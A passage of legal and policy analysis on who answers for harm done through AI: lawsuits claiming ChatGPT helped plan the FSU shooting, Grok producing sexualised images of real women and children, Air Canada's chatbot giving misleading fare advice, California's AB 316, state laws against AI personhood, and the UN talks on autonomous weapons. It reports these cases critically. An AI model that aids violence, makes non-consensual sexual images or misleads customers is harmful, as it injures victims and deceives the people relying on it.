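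OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported. Conway's approach to duty would help Joshi because it looks at the general risk a product creates. But Conway sits in a different federal district, so the Tallahassee court does not have to follow that approach, and courts are more reluctant to hold a company responsible when someone else deliberately commits a crime.

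Survivors, including Reese Gourley, have brought similar suits. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) describes Gourley's case.

### What a company knows and whom it must warn

OpenAI's claim that it could not have known is harder to defend when its staff had seen the warning signs. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she described scenes of gun violence, and that employees had discussed calling the police but the company decided against it. Victims and their families are suing OpenAI in federal court in California for negligence and for aiding the attack.

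OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss these cases too. It denies having a psychotherapist's special duty to give a warning when a patient threatens an identifiable person, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report on the court filings. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quoted the conversations selectively. By the company's count, ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

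A general duty to call the police would have serious drawbacks. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and one in ten million of them is planning a shooting. A detector that catches 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 innocent users would identify 45 of the 50 planners, along with about 50,000 innocent people who had, for example, written a crime novel or made a bad joke. Fewer than one report in a thousand would concern a real plan. Human reviewers could discard many of the false alarms, but they would have to read many private conversations to do it.

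The same arithmetic does not justify letting a chatbot keep helping. If the system stops discussing weapons with all 50,045 flagged users, the novelist is inconvenienced but not visited by the police. A duty to stop is therefore much easier to defend than a duty to report, and most of the allegations about the Florida shooting concern help that ChatGPT gave. OpenAI already accepts both responsibilities in some form. According to Claims Journal (2026), the company says it trains its models to refuse requests that could "meaningfully enable violence" and notifies the police about imminent risks.

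Courts will have to be careful in using such policies as evidence. If a company becomes liable only because it monitored a conversation, its safest course is to stop monitoring. OpenAI made much the same objection to EU officials in 2022. A standard based on the monitoring a reasonable company would do avoids this problem, because a company could not then defend itself by saying it had ignored the danger.

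### "If ChatGPT were a person"

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged role in a shooting at Florida State University. He accused ChatGPT of acting as the gunman's accomplice, issued subpoenas about how OpenAI handles users' threats, and said he was considering criminal liability for the company, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said. Two injured survivors began their own lawsuits with this quotation, in *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) and *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

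The statement implies that ChatGPT is not a person, so it gives no reason to prosecute the software. It also overstates the law. In Florida, someone who helps with a murder can be as guilty as the killer, but only if they intend the crime to happen. A librarian who answered the same questions without realising their purpose would not face murder charges. Software has no intent that a court could recognise, and prosecutors generally have to base a company's guilt on what its employees knew and did, so they would need evidence about people at OpenAI. The subpoenas may be designed to find it.

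Florida's civil case is easier to argue. In June 2026, Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they knowingly released ChatGPT while hiding its risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Because a claim that a company deceived its customers concerns the company's own statements, Florida can pursue it without establishing that ChatGPT is a product and without blaming the company for a user's crime.

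The remedies Florida wants go well beyond truthful advertising. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reported that Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from a third party. The second request would regulate the technology before anyone used it, which the companies have opposed since the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reported that he has also called for a state law that would fine companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes, require them to pay victims and subject them to outside monitoring.

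In September a federal judge sent Florida's suit back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law. Earlier that month, the legal scholar Clay Calvert (2026) had predicted in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* that the suit would serve as a "playbook" for other plaintiffs. On 14 October eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as generally trustworthy and reliable. A company that tells buyers its product is reliable has a weak basis for arguing in court that they should have known not to rely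 on it.

### Grok and the pen

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. They replied to pictures of women with requests to put them in bikinis or transparent underwear, and Grok posted the altered images publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. Elon Musk's company xAI owned both X and Grok.

DogeDesigner, an X account that regularly promotes Musk, defended Grok by writing that criticising it was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad". Musk replied approvingly on 3 January 2026, writing that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X's safety account repeated the warning and said the company removed such material, suspended accounts and worked with the police.

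*The New York Times* calculated that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 41 percent, or about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its broad definition included people of either sex in swimwear. The group did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, so its figure is not a count of people whom Grok undressed without their consent. The estimate for children rests on only about 100 images in the sample, but even if it were ten times too high, Grok would have produced more than 200 such images a day.

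Regulators focused mainly on the company. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation two days later, and on 16 January sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images. The European Commission opened a case on 26 January to determine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features to the network, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires.

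Ofcom could investigate X because people share content there, but it said that the Act did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's separate app. British law was written for content that users show one another, so it did not fit a chatbot that makes an image for one person who never posts it.

The pen comparison is right that a person who asks for a sexual image of a classmate is responsible for asking. But punishing him does not rule out holding the company responsible too, and the comparison fails as a defence of the company for several reasons.

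A pen contributes almost nothing to a drawing. Drawing a realistic nude picture of a stranger with a pen would take rare skill and many hours, while a Grok user needed only a photograph and a few words. The model supplied the body, the lighting and the likeness. X then published the result from Grok's own account, often directly beneath the victim's post, where she and her followers could see it. Musk's comparison with uploading also leaves out the model's contribution, since a person who uploads an illegal image already has one.

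xAI and X had also made choices that no pen maker faces. In August 2025 xAI released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting for sexual material. In December X added a button that let users edit other people's pictures with Grok, without asking the person who had posted them. A journalist at *The Verge* had reported in August that the spicy setting produced topless videos of Taylor Swift when she had not asked for nudity. Consumer groups asked US regulators to investigate that same month. By the time X introduced the button, xAI could hardly have been surprised that people would use it to undress women.

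Above all, the company could change the product after people had started to misuse it, whereas a manufacturer cannot stop a pen it has sold from writing. On 9 January X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, which reduced access but also made the feature part of a paid service. Five days later it said it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. These measures show that the company could have restricted the feature before the launch, although they did not work completely. When Reuters journalists tested Grok later in January with photographs of themselves and colleagues, it still produced sexualised images in response to most of their requests, including some in which they said the person had not consented. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

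## Air Canada's chatbot and the laws against blaming the machine

When Grok undressed women in photographs, Elon Musk blamed the users. A company can also argue the opposite, that the machine acted by itself and nobody else should pay. The standard example is Air Canada, which lost a small claim in 2024 over its website's chatbot. California has since barred the argument from civil lawsuits, and four other states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. All these rules accept the status claim, but most don't settle which person or company should pay.

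### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of buying the ticket. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gives no reduction after a trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund six days later. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay the refund.

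*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated the dispute as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

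Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. By his own figures the damages should have been $670.88, but he made two ten-dollar errors in adding up the fares, both in the airline's favour.

### What the airline argued

The case is famous for the idea that a chatbot is "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which is how Rivers described what Air Canada was suggesting "in effect". He wrote that the airline had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. He called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

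Later accounts often attribute the phrase to the airline itself, including a BBC article quoted in *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill against such defences. But the argument Rivers reported did not depend on the chatbot's autonomy, since it would apply equally to a human employee who gave the wrong advice. Air Canada may have meant something like the common provision in airline contracts that no agent or employee can change the terms. It relied on its tariff, the published terms of carriage, but never gave the tribunal a copy. Even with a copy, it would have had to explain why a rule about changing a contract should excuse misleading a customer about what the contract said.

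Private-law scholars could only guess where the argument came from. In an email discussion titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, Allan and Low, 2024), Barry Allan wondered whether it came from defamation cases where courts had held that Google was not responsible for automated search results. Paul Daly pointed out that parties before this tribunal generally appear without lawyers, so an employee, possibly without legal training, had represented the airline. The argument in the best-known case of a company blaming its AI may therefore have been one unexplained sentence by a non-lawyer.

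Rivers used a version of the tool claim against Air Canada, which had deployed the chatbot. He did not need to know how the chatbot worked, and the airline had not told him. He inferred carelessness mainly from the contradiction between the chatbot's advice and the page it linked to. That was reasonable here, but the decision gives little guidance for cases where a company tested its chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot still gave a customer bad advice.

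### What AB 316 bars

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, a Sacramento Democrat, wrote the bill that added the section, Assembly Bill 316. The Assembly passed the final version by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

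The law firm Baker Botts reads this as covering the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the business that deploys a product built on it. The range of technology covered is also broad, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) mentions search engines and social media algorithms as well as the most advanced models.

The committee supported the bill on the grounds that AI systems "are not responsible actors; they are tools used by human beings". The Organization for Social Media Safety, a sponsor of the bill, said that those who profit from AI should not escape liability by blaming a machine they had intended to be autonomous. Another sponsor, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, did not want victims to wait through decades of litigation. It said courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace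 was subject to the same product liability laws as a corner shop.

TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability and would eliminate arguments about foreseeability and user error. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, complained that legislators were restricting defenses before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. The committee correctly replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability, since a plaintiff still has to prove every element of her claim.

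TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later made a narrower and better objection, that judges might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even where it helped to establish who was at fault. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that senators amended the bill on 2 September to clarify this point. Subdivision (c) now lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defence, present evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault.

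### Blaming the hotel instead of the software

Suppose a hotel in California buys an AI system that learns how much chlorine its pool needs. One night the system adds far too much, and the chlorine injures the lungs of a guest who swims the next morning. She sues the developer and the hotel.

| Developer's argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The system chose the dose by itself | No |
| The hotel had not cleaned the chlorine sensor for three months | Yes, as evidence of the hotel's fault |
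| The guest ignored a sign saying the pool was closed | Yes, as evidence of her own fault |
| The fumes came from chemicals a cleaner had spilled | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| No reasonable developer could have foreseen the danger | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |

The hotel "used" the system, so it cannot blame the software either. But the developer can blame the hotel for neglecting the sensor, and the hotel can blame the developer for selling a system with no maximum dose.

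Suppose the guest has $100,000 in medical bills and lost pay, and the jury awards another $50,000 for pain. If the jury finds the hotel 70 percent at fault and the developer 30 percent, the developer's share is $45,000. California lets her collect the whole $100,000 for medical bills and lost pay from either defendant, so if the hotel is bankrupt, the developer may have to pay $115,000. Without AB 316, both defendants could have argued that the software was an independent cause of the accident, and if the jury had agreed, the guest would have received nothing.

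Foreseeability is the hardest argument to separate from the one California has barred. The developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen such a dose, even though it cannot argue that the system chose the dose autonomously. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the final analysis before the vote, still described the bill as seeking to rule out the claim that an AI "acted unforeseeably," although the amendment expressly allows evidence about foreseeability.

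The wording still makes some difference. A developer that argues about foreseeability invites questions about what it tested and which failures it already knew about. The developer may not have expected the exact dose, but too much chlorine is an obvious danger of a machine that adds chlorine to a pool.

The Assembly's privacy committee identified another argument that may test the statute. Employers are generally not liable for what an employee does outside the scope of the job, and the committee wondered whether the owner of a "rogue" AI would likewise claim that the AI had exceeded its duties. A court might well treat this as a version of the barred defence, but the statute doesn't mention this argument.

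### A defence that hardly anyone had raised

The legislature's analysts doubted that the barred defence was a real problem. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used it successfully. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "a theoretical defense" that did not appear to have been used in California and would probably fail. Baker Botts says that some AI developers have tried this defence, but its main example is Air Canada, which was a deployer and may not have made the argument.

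According to the California State Assembly analysis, AI companies instead argue that the First Amendment or Section 230 protects them, or that the plaintiff has not proved negligence or a defect. AB 316 does not bar any of these arguments. For example, OpenAI could still argue in California, as Law360 reported it has in Florida, that it could not have foreseen a user's attack.

In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, a statement from her office, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell called the law "a simple but powerful guardrail." The law is simple, but its power is doubtful. One of the bill's own supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, said that it did not make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their cases. The State Assembly's worked example supports this view. In it, a company skips safety checks on its navigation software, which then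 accelerates into a closed road and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian wins by proving that the company tested the software carelessly, which she could also have done under the old law.

The privacy committee thought AB 316 could matter most when an AI does something that nobody wanted and that nobody can trace to a human design choice. But a victim is least likely to prove that anyone was careless in those cases, and barring the defendant from blaming the AI does not help her if she cannot establish a claim. A product liability claim might help her, but the bill does not settle whether software is a product.

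No published court decision appears to have applied the statute yet. Its main effect so far may be on companies' contracts and records. Since the hotel can no longer blame the software, it has more reason to demand that the developer cover its losses, and both companies have more reason to keep evidence of tests and maintenance. The law may become more useful as AI systems act more independently and juries become more likely to believe the excuse. Ruling out that excuse early does little harm, provided judges don't read the ban too broadly.

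Treating AI as a tool can also help its developer. In August 2026, a federal appeals court held that the person using Perplexity's AI shopping assistant was the one accessing Amazon's website, not Perplexity or the assistant (Mealey's, 2026). The court noted the limits of its ruling, which concerned access to a website, not an injury. But the ruling shows that a court can deny the software any role of its own and still attribute its actions to the user.

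### States that deny AI personhood

Other states have written the status claim into law more directly. By September 2026, legislators in 12 states had introduced bills to deny AI legal personhood, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had enacted such bills, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

Idaho's law was the first, and it had little to do with liability. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), a law review article, recounts that the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues in 2022 about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but preserves the status of existing companies. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies from granting or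 recognising personhood for AI, plants, weather or astronomical objects.

Neither provision specifies who should pay for harm. If the chlorine accident happened in Idaho or Utah, the provisions would establish only that the guest could not sue the software, which was already the law. Their main effect is to stop judges from developing a legal status for AI case by case. The Utah Code (2024) defines personhood as legal rights and obligations, so the ban also seems to exclude a status with duties but no rights, like the electronic personhood that the European Parliament once wanted the Commission to study.

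Ohio's pending bill, the General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, is much more detailed. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors. It would also make "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm, even if the system was used as intended. Developers would be liable for defects or negligence, but not merely because someone misused their product. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself excuse anyone from liability.

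This comes close to enacting the user-responsibility claim. Under Ohio's bill, the hotel would apparently be responsible for the guest's injury even if it had maintained the sensor perfectly. To recover from the developer, the guest would have to prove a defect or negligence. But the bill defines an "owner" as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" or has authority over an AI system. A developer creates its system, so it might be an owner too, and the distinction between owners and developers would then largely disappear. A court would have to decide which reading the legislature intended.

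A 2026 bill in the Missouri House of Representatives, by contrast, defines an end-user as someone who "does not have control over the AI system" but relies on it for particular tasks. The bill therefore includes the status claim but contradicts the control claim. If its definition is accurate, that is a reason not to make ordinary users pay for a system's mistakes.

Kentucky may extend the idea to criminal law. In September 2026, Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative from Lexington, proposed a law confirming that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Criminal law already covers people who deliberately commit crimes through others or with software. Someone who tricks a courier into carrying drugs is guilty, and so is a fraudster who uses software to write deceptive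 emails. Cases where an AI system does something criminal that nobody intended are harder, because most serious offences require human intent, and declaring that AI is not a person does not supply it.

The declarations about sentience do even less to settle liability. A company has no feelings, but courts order companies to pay damages every day.

### Personhood and shell companies

More practically, supporters of these laws worry that companies could use AI personhood to shed liability. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) traces the phrase "responsibility laundering" to an article by Joanna Bryson and two co-authors, who argued that people could hide behind autonomous proxies. If the chlorine system were a legal person with no money, the guest would be as badly off as the customer whose purchasing agent had no assets.

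AI Frontiers acknowledges this risk but argues that a limited legal status might also make advanced AI agents easier to hold accountable. An agent that pursued its own goals would need money and computing power, so a court could fine it or cut off its computing power. The article concedes that nobody yet knows whether such penalties would influence an AI system's behaviour. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) goes further, objecting that the new laws close the question of personhood permanently. That is an exaggeration, since a legislature can repeal a statute, although it may be slow to act.

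The bans also do not prevent an older way of avoiding liability. Suppose the developer creates a subsidiary with $10,000 in the bank and has it sell and operate the chlorine system. The guest may win a $115,000 judgment and collect less than a tenth of it. The developer does not need AI personhood for this, because the subsidiary is already a legal person.

Ohio's bill would address this problem by letting a claimant pursue the parent company if she could prove, for example, that the parent had deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages. But she would need evidence of the parent's intentions, which she could probably get only from the companies' own records.

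## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. In 2019, governments meeting in Geneva agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions about using these weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Idaho and Utah later took a similar position when they passed laws to stop judges and officials from treating AI as a person. The governments in Geneva still accept the 2019 principle but disagree about whether it requires new law, and in November 2026 they put off a decision on binding rules until 2028.

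### A convention that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that may cause excessive or indiscriminate injury. Its parties deal with each type of weapon in a separate protocol, which binds only the countries that join it. A 1995 protocol, for example, banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite that protocol as a precedent.

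The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The rule keeps the main military powers in the talks because none of them can be outvoted, but it also lets any of them limit the result. Experts first met to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all of them and also works by consensus.

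### Treating a weapon as a weapon

In 2019, the parties endorsed the group's eleven guiding principles, which are political commitments and not legally binding. The first is that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies fully to autonomous weapons. Another is that policymakers should not anthropomorphize these technologies.

Paul Scharre had argued for the second point four years earlier, in the *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Way Ahead* (2015) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Scharre had previously led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. "Machines are tools, and we should take care not to see them as agents," he told the diplomats. He thought they should ask whether people could use a weapon lawfully, rather than whether the weapon could make decisions about proportionality.

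A torpedo can't weigh civilian lives against the value of sinking a ship, but that doesn't make torpedoes illegal. The captain has to make that judgment before firing. This is much harder if the weapon will search for days, because she has to judge in advance everything it might meet. Scharre did not think the word "tool" removed this problem. He called a world in which people no longer took part in decisions about life and death "a disturbing future", though he thought computers might one day be better than people at telling a rifle from a rake.

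### The American version of the tool claim

The United States has worked out this position in more detail than most governments. *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a US working paper, set out the three rules of IHL that matter most for these weapons. Combatants may attack military targets but not civilians. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. The United States pointed out that these rules impose duties on combatants and parties to a conflict, not on machines.

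The United States has also argued that "smart" weapons can no more violate international humanitarian law than "dumb" ones, and that machines are not intervening moral agents. In law, when one person's act leads to harm through another person's free choice, that choice can sometimes relieve the first person of responsibility. If a commander launches a drone and its software picks the wrong house, in the American view the software's "choice" does not relieve her of responsibility. California's legislators later applied similar reasoning to civil lawsuits when they barred the defence that an AI had acted autonomously.

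Unlike many companies, the United States does not place all responsibility on the user. In its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), it held designers, developers, officials who authorise a purchase or deployment, commanders and operators each responsible for their own decisions under IHL. It also does not assume that a weapon will do what its user directs, and says armed forces have to achieve this through realistic testing, training and displays that operators can understand.

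The United States concluded in 2019 that existing international humanitarian law (IHL) "provides a comprehensive framework" for autonomy in weapons. The claim that AI is merely a tool does little to support that conclusion. A landmine is also merely a tool, and IHL has long bound the soldiers who lay mines. But governments thought the general rules did not protect civilians well enough, so the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has a separate protocol on mines, which the United States has joined.

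### Human judgment or human control

Many governments and campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control" over weapons. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase from the Pentagon's 2012 policy. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States explained the difference with the example of an operator who can control every aspect of a weapon but is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" that the system recommends. She has control but exercises little, if any, judgment. In the opposite case, a US Air Force safety system takes control from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground, flies the aircraft as he would have wanted, and returns control once the danger has passed.

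The risk that operators will approve strikes by reflex is a good argument against any rule that only requires a person to approve each strike. The operator may become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision she had little part in. Something like this happened in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The United States told the Geneva group that studies of such accidents had often found operator error, which better training could prevent. But a Pentagon advisory board reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software, which suggests that the crews' mistake was partly to follow their training.

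The example does not show that judgment can replace control. An operator who studies every recommendation but cannot stop the weapon is no better able to prevent a wrongful strike. The Pentagon's own policy reflects this by requiring clear procedures for switching a system's functions on and off.

"Appropriate" is also a vague standard. The United States defends it as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human involvement differs between weapons. A ship's Phalanx gun, for instance, has to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a human gunner could. That is a good reason not to require the same level of involvement for every weapon, but an army can't tell from the word "appropriate" whether it has too little.

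Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the experts in March that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This goes too far as a legal claim, since a commander who launches a weapon she knows she cannot control can be held accountable for launching it. The coalition has a better point about prevention, because without control she cannot correct a mistake even if she notices it in time.

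### Targets the operator did not know about

In its 2019 paper, the United States described three ways to use autonomy in a weapon. In the first, an operator identifies an enemy missile launcher and fires a missile that homes in on the launcher with its own sensors. In the second, a machine helps a person choose, as when a radar system works out where incoming rockets came from. In the third, a weapon selects and engages specific targets that the operator did not know of when she switched it on.

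The last of these is the hardest to reconcile with the tool claim, because nobody aimed the weapon at the particular target it hits. The United States gives the examples of anti-tank mines and systems that shoot down incoming projectiles. A commander who lays mines in a mountain pass doesn't know which tank will set one off, but she intends to hit enemy tanks. The United States argues that such a general intention can satisfy the rule of distinction if the weapon is reliable enough. The commander must also judge that the risk to civilians is not excessive and take precautions, such as issuing warnings, monitoring the weapon and setting it to self-destruct if it misses.

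These examples favour the American argument, because an incoming rocket is a military target wherever it appears and little else looks like one. People are much harder to classify. A man with a rifle may be a shepherd guarding his flock, and IHL protects even an enemy soldier once he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight.

A drone built to attack armed fighters might recognise 90 percent of them but mistake one civilian in a hundred for a fighter. In an abandoned factory district with 50 fighters and 10 civilians, it would attack 45 fighters and probably no civilians. In a town with 50 fighters and 5,000 civilians, it would attack 45 fighters and about 50 civilians. The weapon and its software are identical in both places, so whether an attack is lawful depends largely on where the commander sends it.

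The United States acknowledges this. Its 2020 paper lists the facts a commander should consider, including how many civilians are likely to be present, how well the weapon performs and how common military targets are in the area. The American position is therefore a reasonably good account of who is responsible, even in the hardest scenario. A commander who knows these figures and sends the drone into the town has made a decision that a court can judge. But she controls only the place, the time and the type of target, not which people the drone attacks. She can judge the risk properly only if the drone's error rate in that town is the same as in testing. If there were no armed shepherds on the test range, for example, the results might make the drone look far safer than it is.

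Circumstances can also change after launch. The Pentagon requires autonomous weapons to finish an attack within the time the commander intended, or to stop or ask for further instructions. The United States gives the example of a ceasefire that takes effect after a commander has authorised a strike. A time limit reduces the danger of an outdated order but does not help a soldier who surrenders two minutes after the drone takes off.

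The best American argument for such weapons is that they might spare civilians. The United States suggests that a weapon able to recognise enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminating than a minefield or an artillery barrage, and that armed forces might even have to use it as a precaution. If that is right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. But the argument depends on what the commander would otherwise have done, because a drone that is safer than a minefield may be more dangerous than a patrol that can take prisoners.

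### Who answers for a malfunction

The United States proposed in 2020 that using a machine should never excuse a person from legal responsibility. In the same list of conclusions, it proposed that unintended harm to civilians from accidents or malfunctions "is not a violation of IHL as such". The two statements are compatible because under IHL people answer for their decisions, which a court must judge by the information available at the time. If a well-tested weapon fails in a way that nobody could have foreseen, nobody has made an unlawful decision. The words "as such" matter because an accident may follow from an earlier violation, such as a decision to use a weapon that often failed in tests.

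| Why an autonomous weapon killed civilians | Did someone violate IHL? | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The commander intended to kill them | Yes | The commander, for a war crime, and the state |
| The commander sent it into a crowded market, knowing it often mistook civilians for fighters | Yes | The commander, possibly for a war crime, and the state |
| The army bought it without testing it properly | Possibly | The state, and perhaps officials under national law |
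| A well-tested weapon failed in a way nobody could foresee | No | Nobody under IHL, though the state may choose to pay |

The principle that accountability cannot pass to a machine rules out blaming the weapon, but it does not guarantee that a person or a government will be held accountable. State laws against AI personhood have the same limitation.

Victims also have little chance of successfully suing the manufacturer. In July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its crew, who were using the Aegis combat system, had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter. Relatives of some of the victims sued the US government and companies that had built the ship's weapon systems. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because US law bars lawsuits over combat in wartime, and held that the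 same policy protected the manufacturers. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. A person gave the order to fire on the airliner, but the relatives of people killed by an autonomous weapon would face the same obstacle. Product liability law offers them much less help than it gave the victims of the Autopilot crash in Florida.

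### Sparrow's argument and the replies

*Killer Robots* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, makes the best-known argument that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's crimes. Sparrow imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have surrendered. He argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he considered three candidates for that responsibility.

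The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns and chooses for itself will do things they could not predict. The commander ordered the mission, but the more the machine decides for itself, the less its choice of target follows from her orders. The machine made the choice, but it cannot suffer, so it cannot be meaningfully punished. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to fully control but are not fully responsible for what they do. He concluded that using the weapons would be unethical.

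Sparrow's argument is a military version of the responsibility gap, and it can be answered in the same way, by saying that the commander is to blame for choosing an unpredictable weapon. This reply is convincing where the kind of harm was foreseeable. It changes Sparrow's conclusion but does not entirely refute it, because if a weapon's unpredictability makes using it blameworthy, governments have good reason to prohibit such weapons.

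Some critics look to **command responsibility**, the rule that makes a commander criminally liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The rule doesn't directly fit a weapon, because a machine cannot commit a crime for the commander to prevent. A court that treated the machine as a disobedient soldier would be anthropomorphizing it. The rule fits better when the subordinates are people. A general who learned that her officers were sending unreliable drones into villages, and did nothing, could be liable for the officers' crimes.

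Courts could also prosecute the officer who launched the weapon, but most war crimes require intent or something close to it. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Military investigators blamed human error, made worse by equipment failures, and found that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict. They decided the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none. Much of the gap that Sparrow attributes to autonomous weapons therefore already exists, but such weapons could widen it by making unintended attacks more common.

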